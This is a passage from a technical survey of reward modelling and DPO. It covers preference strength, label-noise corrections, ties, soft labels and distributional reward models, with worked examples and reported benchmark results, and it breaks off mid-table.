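They tested the idea by training policies with DPO on UltraFeedback, although the same loss would work for a reward model. They took the strength of each preference from the dataset's scores, which language models had assigned. In the "iterative" version, they matched every pair with two weaker ones. In the "random" version, they matched pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with win rates against plain DPO as judged by a separate reward model.

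| Method | Accuracy on held-out labels | Win rate against plain DPO | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight from scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

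The rows for margins and weights from scores allow an unusually direct comparison because both methods used the same strength information. Their ranking accuracy was nearly equal, but the margin produced a much better policy. This may be partly because a margin in DPO moves the policy further from its reference model, however good the strength information is. Training with a constant margin equal to the average score difference would help test this, since a margin of 1 may have been smaller than that average.

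Of the two versions with preference comparisons, the iterative version ranked held-out pairs far more accurately, but the random version produced better responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version gained accuracy on weak pairs but lost it on strong ones, and suggest that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences. On RewardBench, which uses other data, the iterative version scored 76.7% and the random version 78.9%.

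The iterative version's accuracy gain may have nothing to do with strength. When the researchers replaced its comparison labels with uninformative ones, accuracy on held-out labels rose slightly, while win rates fell. They conclude that the gain may come mainly from how the iterative version samples pairs. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy alone would have picked the iterative version and ended up with a weaker policy.

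In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of randomly matched preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. The random version again had the highest win rate (62.2%, versus 56.9% for margins from scores and 50.7% for weights), but weights gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Both experiments used language models to judge strength, so it remains unclear whether people can make these comparisons consistently.

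### Learning the thresholds from the ratings

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nothing in the margin or weighted loss explains how people choose a rating. Developers have to guess whether "much better" deserves a margin of 3 or 1, and guess again if the scale changes. The researchers instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. In its symmetric form, the probability that an annotator rates A better than B by at least level k is

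P(rating ≥ k) = σ(gap − ζ_k)

The thresholds ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ mark where "slightly better", "better" and "much better" begin, and the model learns them together with the scores. If they are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 1, the model predicts "slightly better" 24% of the time, "better" 26%, "much better" 12%, a tie 20%, and some preference for B 18%.

The loss is the negative log probability of the rating that the annotator gave. For the strongest rating, this is exactly a margin loss with a learned margin, here 3. For weaker ratings, even a single label limits how far the model separates the responses, which neither a weight nor a fixed margin can do. A "slightly better" label pulls the gap towards 1.0, halfway between its two thresholds. If the gap has already reached 3, the label pushes it down with a gradient of magnitude 0.74, whereas standard training would still push it up with a gradient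 of magnitude 0.05.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can fit every rating, it can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its scores and learned thresholds by an ever larger number. They prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds, but the developer still has to set the size of that penalty by hand.

They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested them on two reward model benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Across the six combinations of base model and dataset, the symmetric ordinal model averaged 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for weights and 75.4% for margins. On RM-Bench, it averaged 63.8%, compared with 62.0% for weights and 62.8% for margins. The ordinal model had the highest overall score in only 7 of the 12 comparisons, and neither weights nor margins consistently beat the other. The comparisons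 didn't include a standard reward model, so they can't show whether weights or margins are better than ignoring strength.

A separate test compared the ordinal model with a standard one, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench and the standard model made 433. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 0.501 on average, compared with 3.827 for the standard model. This suggests that the ordinal model makes fewer confident mistakes, but its errors may be smaller partly because its scores span a narrower range. The penalty on thresholds tends to keep all the scores close together, while standard training over the eight passes used here can push them far apart. Dividing each model's average error size by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs would make the comparison fairer.

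The ordinal model also predicted preference strength better than the margin model. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one level of the annotator's rating 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for a margin model whose thresholds were fitted after training.

Shifting every training label by one level hardly changed performance, because the learned thresholds adapted. This could help with a vendor whose annotators rarely use "much better". If several vendors use the scale differently, the method could be extended to learn separate thresholds for each.

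### Reward gaps and Anchor Gaps

Most of these methods give strong preferences more influence. Ada-Pref does too; *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as learning larger scaling factors for clear pairs than for ambiguous ones. GAPO (Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization) appears to do the reverse. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) give less weight to pairs with a large "Anchor Gap" and find more wrong labels among them.

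There is no contradiction, because the Anchor Gap isn't the reward gap. GAPO trains a policy directly, and its version of the reward gap is the difference between the average log probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. For each batch, it makes a small temporary change to the policy's parameters, in the direction that most reduces the batch's average reward gap. A pair's Anchor Gap, Γ, is how far its own reward gap falls as a result. The pair's weight is then

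β · σ(γ − β·Γ)

where β and γ are constants that the developer sets. Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.5. If one pair's reward gap falls from 2.0 to 1.9, its Anchor Gap is 0.1 and its weight is 1.15. If another's falls from 0.3 to −0.2, its Anchor Gap is 0.5 and its weight is 0.76. In this case, the pair with the larger reward gap gets more weight. In general, the size of the reward gap plays no direct part in the formula.

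To see which pairs lost influence, Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random and tracked 2,000 pairs. After one pass through the data, reversed labels made up 30.1% of the fifth with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. The Anchor Gap therefore helps somewhat to identify label errors, but about 70% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were still correct, so filtering out that fifth would discard more good labels than bad ones.

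GAPO improved the policies. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with GAPO on unaltered labels averaged a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2 across three random seeds, compared with 31.4% for SimPO, a similar method without the Anchor Gap. Each GAPO training step took about twice as long, but SimPO reached only 33.0% even with two passes. Cho and colleagues didn't train a reward model this way, so whether that would help is unknown.

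To a first approximation, the Anchor Gap is proportional to the dot product of the pair's gradient and the batch's average gradient. It therefore resembles the influence score described earlier, with a batch in place of the validation set. The pairs with the highest influence scores weren't the best to train on, which fits GAPO's success in giving such pairs less weight.

A developer can also learn from the data whether to give pairs with large reward gaps more weight or less. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) sets each pair's weight to σ(a · gap + b), where the gap is DPO's implicit reward gap. A small neural network computes a and b from that gap and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. For fixed a and b, the weight rises with the gap if a is positive and falls if a is negative, so the method can favour clear pairs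 in one part of the data and close ones in another.

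## Modelling label noise in the loss

Weighting and margin methods treat every label as a true record of what the annotator preferred. A developer can instead build a flip rate, the assumed share of reversed labels, into the loss. This is meant to make the reward model predict what people would have chosen if no label had been reversed. The result depends heavily on the assumed flip rate, which the developer usually can't estimate from the labels alone.

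### A constant flip rate

The simplest version gives every pair the same flip rate, e. If a share p of people truly prefer response A, the share of labels that favour A is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A to response B (p), and that each label has a 10% chance of being flipped (e). The share of labels favoring A (q) is then expected to be 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. With many labels, the standard loss leads the model to a reward gap of 1.52, which implies 82%, when the correct gap is 2.20. The majority's choice still scores higher as long as e is below 0.5, so flips at a constant rate shrink the gaps but don't change the order of the responses.

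Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced a debiased loss for preference pairs that undoes this shrinkage:

[(1 − e) · L(label) − e · L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

L(label) is the standard loss, and L(reversed label) is the loss with the other response as the winner. The corrected loss was designed for DPO and has also been shown to work for reward models. The flip-rate model comes from research on classifiers, including a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. In the example, 10% of labels are flipped and A wins in 82% of the recorded labels. The loss for "A wins" therefore gets a total coefficient of (0.9 × 0.82 − 0.1 × 0.18) / 0.8, or 0.90, and the loss for "B wins" gets 0.10, so the model learns the true 90% preference for A.

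Label smoothing, an older and more common technique, adds the second term where the debiased loss subtracts it:

(1 − e) · L(label) + e · L(reversed label)

Smoothing has the same effect on the target as a second round of flips. With e at 0.1, it moves the target to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 76%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 82%.

Forward correction applies the flip rate to the model's predicted probability instead:

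−log[(1 − e) · σ(gap) + e · σ(−gap)]

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased because its average on noisy labels differs from that of the standard loss on clean ones. But with enough labels, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 82%. This happens when σ(gap) is 90%, which is the true preference, so this loss recovers it too.

### What happens with one label per pair

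These targets assume many labels for each pair, or many similar pairs. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the gap in its own direction when e is 0.1.

| Current gap | Standard | Label smoothing | Debiased | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.006 |

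With smoothing, the gradient reaches zero at a reward gap of 2.2 and then reverses, so a single label can't push the two rewards further apart than that. This limit is why smoothing can help with finite data even though its target of 76% is wrong. A large model may memorise individual labels, which can do more harm than the wrong target.

The debiased loss has the opposite weakness, because its gradient never fades to zero. The gradient's magnitude always exceeds that of the standard loss by e / (1 − 2e), here 0.125. If a pair has only one label and the model can fit that pair separately, the loss keeps falling without limit as the reward gap grows. The correction works only if opposing labels on similar pairs cancel the extra gradient.

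The debiased loss also becomes unstable as e approaches 0.5, because it divides by 1 − 2e. For a pair with a given true preference, random flips give the loss a variance of e(1 − e) · gap² / (1 − 2e)². That is 0.14 times the squared gap when e is 0.1 and 6 times when e is 0.4. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove implies that training needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45.

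Overestimating e causes trouble too. If the true rate is 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.2, the corrected share in the example is (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 103%. No reward gap can match that, so the gap grows for as long as training continues.

### Testing a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2 Large had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The researchers reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. When they trained a reward model and then a policy against it, the policy's average true reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. With DPO, smoothing did worse than the standard loss (0.83 versus 0.88), while the debiased loss reached 0.99. The researchers chose the flip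 rate themselves, so they knew the correct value of e, which a developer normally doesn't.

On HH-RLHF, where the rate of label noise is unknown, they tried four values of e from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best held-out accuracy with 0.1. They then measured how much training improved a Llama 2 policy's win rate over its starting point. The improvement was 51.2% with the debiased loss, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. They tuned e for the debiased loss and reused it for smoothing, which may have put smoothing at a disadvantage.

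Held-out accuracy mostly shows which setting overfits less, because flipping labels at a constant rate doesn't change which response should score higher. The best-performing value of 0.1 is therefore not an estimate of how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong. Easy pairs are better evidence because they put an upper limit on the flip rate e. If e is the same for all pairs, at most a share 1 − e of the labels in any group can agree. If 97% of labels agree on simple factual questions, e can be at most 3%.

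### When harder pairs attract more errors

That 3% limit applies to difficult pairs only if the error rate is constant, which is unlikely. Few annotators would prefer gibberish to a fluent answer, but many might miss a wrong digit in a drug dose. If more than half of them miss it, the wrong answer wins the vote, and a correction with a constant e below 0.5 will widen the gap in its favour.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, using logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the policy gives them, and DPO's implicit rewards. The estimate goes into the forward-corrected loss, and training alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. A label with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect on the policy, and one with a higher rate pushes the policy toward the other response.

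They tested this on UltraFeedback by reversing labels according to a rule based on such features. With 40% of labels reversed, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO, 53.9% for smoothing and 47.7% for the debiased loss with a constant rate. The test suited the method, because the errors followed a fixed rule and the flip model used some of the same features. On unaltered labels, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the policy's win rate was almost the same as plain DPO's (66.9% and 67.0%).

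Allowing flip rates above 0.5 also creates an ambiguity. A 90% preference for A with 10% flips and a 10% preference for A with 90% flips both produce labels that favour A 82% of the time. The way training begins can determine which explanation the method learns. On a second dataset with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97% to 99% when Xu and colleagues gave the flip model a head start, and 77% to 85% when they didn't.

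### Leaving out labels that don't fit

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, from May 2026, avoids estimating a rate for each example. Its method, SelectiveRM, trains on single responses labelled good or bad. At each training step, it does the following:

1. It represents every prompt and response as a vector, using a frozen language model, so that similar texts are close together.
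2. It predicts a score for each response with the current reward model.
3. It computes a cost for matching any example's label to any example's prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two texts plus the loss from judging that prediction against that label.
4. It finds the cheapest overall matching, which is an optimal transport problem. The matching only has to cover a fraction κ of the data, set to 1 minus the estimated share of bad labels.
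5. It updates the reward model using the matched labels. Unmatched labels have no effect in that step.

Suppose ten responses are nearly identical, and annotators labelled eight good and two bad. If κ is 0.8, the optimal matching will usually leave out the two bad labels, and the model learns to rate all ten as good. In effect, this is a signed filter that runs again at every step. It removes careless labels, but it would also remove the labels of two people who apply a different standard.

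The researchers used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, to estimate the share of incorrect labels. They estimated 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.09% for UltraFeedback, far below the 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP mentioned earlier. The two high figures may partly result from how the data was formatted. The researchers counted 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that they treated each response as a separate example. If both responses in a pair are good, the rejected one would then be labelled "bad", and a model that judges responses one at a time would rate it as good even though the comparison was sound.

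To test SelectiveRM, the researchers converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into good and bad labels and reversed 20% of the training labels. They compared SelectiveRM with standard training and 15 other methods for noisy labels by measuring R² on unaltered test labels. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. R² rose from 0.087 with standard training to 0.308 with SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method reached 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752, so existing techniques could already achieve much of the improvement.

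Leaving labels out contributed more to the results than comparing texts did. On UltraFeedback, partial matching without the text distances gave an R² of 0.450, while full matching with them gave 0.413. Results were best when κ was close to the true share of unreversed labels, so a poor noise estimate would make them worse. The researchers chose these three datasets for their low estimated noise and didn't test the method on HH-RLHF or SHP, where it would ignore 39% to 48% of the labels.

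Policies trained against SelectiveRM also scored higher on three safety benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench and from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT. The judge counted refusals as safe and didn't rate helpfulness, so a reward model that favoured refusals would also raise these scores.

### Estimating flip rates from a few clean labels

Several of the same researchers returned to the problem in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026). They point out that flip rates for individual examples generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so they set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels, which a developer might get from expert checks or repeated annotation.

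CleanRM estimates two rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad response gets a good one. If r is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one, the recovered label is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose 80% of a certain kind of response are good, μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1. Annotators then label 58% of them good. The formula turns each good label into 1.5 and each bad label into −0.17. Neither is a meaningful label by itself, but their average is 0.80, the correct share. CleanRM adjusts μ and ν until the recovered labels match the clean labels on similar texts, again using optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with a debiased loss. For a good label, the loss is

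[(1 − ν) · L(good) − μ · L(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for a bad label μ and ν swap places, as do "good" and "bad". When μ and ν both equal e, this is the debiased loss for a constant flip rate.

Pan and colleagues used the same three datasets but made the chance of a label flip depend on how a model trained on clean labels scored each response. They compared CleanRM with 20 other methods, eight of which also used the clean labels. The table shows R² for some of these methods.

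| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (best competitor with clean labels) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

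When CleanRM used one flip rate for every example, it lost about 46% of its gain over standard training on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This shows that CleanRM can recover varying flip rates, but the researchers had built that variation into the data, so the result doesn't show how much real rates vary. CleanRM also wasn't best on every measure. Its mean absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for one competitor.

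The method needs few clean labels. In tests on UltraFeedback, its gains levelled off once it used about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. In HH-RLHF, 3% would be about 4,800 pairs. The method also raised a Qwen3 policy's HarmBench score from 0.665 to 0.794, compared with 0.749 for TrainRef.

### From single responses to pairs

CleanRM learns from labels on single responses. Pan and colleagues leave pairs to future work, but the loss is easy to adapt. "Good" becomes "A is better", "bad" becomes "B is better", and L becomes the usual log loss on the reward gap. Separate error rates for the two labels are useful for pairs because annotators often make one mistake more than the other. For example, if A is the shorter response, annotators might wrongly choose B 30% of the time when A is better, but wrongly choose A only 10% of the time when B is better.

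The estimator would also need to change so that its estimates stay consistent when the responses swap places, with μ for the pair (A, B) equal to ν for (B, A). It would need a way to measure how similar two pairs are, too, since two comparisons can involve similar texts but differ in the detail that decides the choice.

Defining a clean label is the harder problem. CleanRM assumes that each example has one true answer, which may be reasonable when a response either follows an instruction or doesn't. But a comparison on which people's preferences split 70 to 30 has no single correct label. The clean data would have to record the vote share, which takes many careful annotators per pair.

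### Mistakes and tastes can produce the same labels

Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed answer, 30% prefer a brief one, and every label is accurate. A developer who assumes a 30% flip rate will compute a corrected share of (0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6), which is 100%. The debiased loss then treats the preference for brevity as labelling error and trains the model to predict that everyone prefers the detailed answer.

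Adding any number of labels from new annotators would not expose the mistake, because every row of this table produces the same 70/30 split and the same 58% agreement rate between two different people. The last column shows how often one person would give the same answer twice, if people have fixed preferences and each label has an independent chance of being reversed.

| True preference for A | Flip rate | Labels for A | Same person agrees with themselves |
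|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 82% |
| 83% | 20% | 70% | 68% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 58% |

Flip-rate models assume that people disagree because some labels are wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies a similar assumption in standard RLHF, that combining the labels of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. An example in *CleanRM* shows how easily differences in values can be confused with mistakes. One response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues say that neither quality always matters more, but they still treat votes for empathy as noise if the "true preference" is for practical help.

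The most direct way to tell the rows apart is to ask the same people again, as described earlier. If self-agreement is near 100%, the split reflects stable differences between people, and the developer should not correct it. If it is near 58%, people are answering inconsistently. People can also repeat the same mistake consistently, so an expert still needs to check factual questions.

Labels can also split because people with no preference are forced to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, answers that don't fit a two-way choice, or both. If 40% of people prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and guess, the labels again split 70 to 30. Self-agreement would be 70%, almost the same as in the third row of the table. Offering a tie option would distinguish the two cases.

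Clean labels help only if they represent the people whose preferences the model should learn. If one expert who likes detailed answers supplies them all, CleanRM would tend to treat the preferences of the 30% who favour brevity as label noise and estimate a high flip rate. Its loss would then remove their preferences from the reward model more thoroughly than a loss with a constant flip rate of 10% would.

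### What reversed labels can test

The main experiments in this section tested methods by adding errors to data that the researchers treated as correct. Two of the teams first removed the weakest pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only movie-review pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1. Before reversing any labels, Xu and colleagues dropped UltraFeedback pairs with score differences of 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The reversed labels therefore contradict fairly clear preferences. A method that ignores or reverses them will score well, even if it would do the same to labels from annotators who sincerely disagree with the majority.

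Testing how these methods handle ambiguity would require pairs with many votes each. A developer could train on one randomly chosen vote per pair and check whether the reward model recovers the vote shares on held-out pairs. If the votes contain few mistakes, a debiased loss with a flip rate of 0.2 should overstate the majority's share, turning a 60/40 split into 67/33 and a 75/25 split into 92/8.

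## Keeping weak pairs as ties, soft labels or distributions of reward

A developer can keep a split vote instead of correcting it, either by training the reward model to predict a tie, a vote share or a spread of scores, or by training separate models for different groups. Most of these methods need more than one vote per pair, and some can't distinguish a near-tie from a diverging pair.

### Ties as a third outcome

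The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so developers usually discard tied pairs or make annotators pick a winner. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the model by assuming that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold, α:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−gap − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets α to ln 3, or about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, A wins 47.5% of the time, B wins 10.9%, and they tie 41.5%.

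The loss for a win is the margin loss described earlier, with α as the margin. The loss for a tie is −log P(tie), which pulls the gap towards zero. At a gap of 1, a tie label narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.37, whereas a forced choice for A would widen it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Rao and Kupper's model is an ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds. Their model is therefore the simplest case of the one that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted to strength ratings.

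Davidson's 1970 alternative keeps the Bradley-Terry odds among the decided votes. At a gap of 1, A wins 2.7 times as often as B in Davidson's model and 4.4 times as often in Rao and Kupper's.

Forcing people to choose also changes the gap the model learns. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people who see a tie pick at random. In the example above, A would then get 47.5% plus half of 41.5%, or 68% of the votes, and a standard reward model would learn a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. This smaller gap still predicts forced choices correctly, but it reflects random guesses as well as the difference in quality. Their experiments used ties labelled by language models, not people.

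Chen and colleagues tested whether ties harm training. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they sampled 32 translations from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to standard DPO training with the slightly better translation as the winner, the policy got worse. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used either tie model, it did not. The harm therefore came from naming a winner, although the ties protected performance rather than improving it. (A metric decided which pairs were tied, so the test says little about how people use a tie option.)

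A tie model suits near-ties but not diverging pairs. α is the same for every pair, so the model predicts the same share of ties whenever two responses have equal scores. If five annotators rate A "much better" and five rate B "much better", the model learns a score gap of zero and predicts that half of people will call the pair a tie, though none of the annotators did.

### Vote shares as training targets

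A soft label replaces the yes-or-no label with a number p between 0 and 1, such as the vote share:

−p · log σ(gap) − (1 − p) · log σ(−gap)

The gradient is zero when σ(reward gap) equals the soft label p, so a pair with a 60/40 vote settles at a gap of 0.41, even if the model can fit that pair separately.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss for ties and strength ratings too, counting a tie as 0.5 and "slightly better" as 0.75. In their experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models, and replacing some clear pairs with ties helped even with the total number of pairs unchanged.

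Their method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. This holds for votes but can fail for strength ratings. If everyone finds A slightly better, the average label is 0.75, but 100% of people prefer A. HelpSteer3 contains many pairs close to this case, since its annotators mostly agreed even when their preferences were slight. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators would then predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own.

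Afsharrad and colleagues describe an earlier method with the same weakness. It assigns targets such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four levels of preference strength, but nothing in the data determines those numbers.

Tests on real votes have given mixed results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on vote shares and on majority labels, then measured accuracy on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

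| Training data | Target | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote share | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote share | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority label | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Vote shares did better than majority labels in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference favoured majority labels. Soft labels are meant to change the size of the reward gaps more than their direction, so accuracy is not the main reason to use them.

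The vote share is unreliable when there are only a few votes. A 5–0 vote gives a target of 1, which sets no limit on the reward gap. Adding one imaginary vote to each side, a form of label smoothing, lowers the target to 6/7 and limits the gap to 1.79. Another option is to train on individual votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found that when each image in a classification dataset had only a few labels, cycling through those labels or sampling one per pass worked better than training on their average. Sampling has the same expected loss as soft labels, so the difference must arise during training. This benefit has not been tested in reward models.

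### What a single score leaves out

Suppose people rate four responses from 1 to 5. Everyone gives A a 3, B a 2 and C a 4, while half of people give D a 5 and half give it a 1. In head-to-head votes, A always beats B, always loses to C and splits evenly with D, so it wins half of its votes. D also wins half of its votes, because half of people rank it first and half rank it last. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all the pairs gives A and D the same score.

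*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result behind this example. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received. A Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that the data covers all pairs equally and that the model can give any response any score.

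The ranking can contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of people like a detailed answer best, then a moderate one, then a brief one. The other 40% like the moderate answer best, then the brief one, then the detailed one.

| Response | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to moderate | Preferred to brief | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Moderate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
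| Brief | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the model to these votes gives the moderate answer a score 0.31 higher than the detailed one, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer the moderate answer, when only 40% do. Adding more labels won't fix this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three votes.

The moderate answer may be a sensible compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But the Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If leaving it out benefits 80% of users by 1 point each and harms the other 20% by 10 points each, the average user loses 1.2 points, yet the reward model learns to leave it out. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit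 from comparisons alone. But they warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could let the people with the most extreme views dominate.

Hidden context does less harm when it affects every response similarly. If annotators' errors have the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit.

### Ordinary reward models on contested pairs

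In principle, a standard reward model trained on every vote should learn small reward gaps for evenly split pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on the majority label and others on each annotator's label as a separate example. They then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

The models scored the two responses almost as far apart on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when they had trained on every label. For example, the scores from a model trained to predict the aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

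Some of this decisiveness may be justified, because a 3–1 vote can count as a diverging pair, and the correct prediction for it may well be 75%. But the models also had to predict disagreement from the text of responses they had never seen, which is harder than fitting known vote shares.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well models detect diverging pairs using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of disagreement. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.438 to 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 to 0.489 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Two larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

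### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how much people's scores for a response vary, as well as their average. Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model works as follows:

1. For each response, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s. It treats one annotator's reward for the response as a random draw from the normal distribution with those values.
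2. The annotator's preference depends on the difference between the draws for A and B. This difference has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B.
3. The correlation, ρ, allows for the fact that a person tends to judge similar responses alike. During training, it is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.
4. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Negative differences work the same way in favour of B.
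5. The area under the curve in each range gives the predicted share of annotators choosing each label. Training reduces the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the real ones.

This model can separate the two cases that a tie model confuses. Suppose the two means are equal and ρ is 0.

| Standard deviation of each response | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
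|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 24% |

The first row describes a near-tie and the second a diverging pair. The correlation accounts for pairs whose responses divide people in the same way. For example, if both replies to a grieving user are secular, religious users may dislike both and secular users may like both. Each reply is then divisive, but few people strongly prefer one to the other. With standard deviations of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the predicted share of ties rises from 19% to 40%.

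To detect disagreement, Zhang and colleagues compared the difference between the two responses' mean rewards with the sum of the rewards' standard deviations. They also tested an earlier version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which assumes no correlation and ignores ties and preference strength. Finally, they tested a classifier that predicts the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5.

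| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
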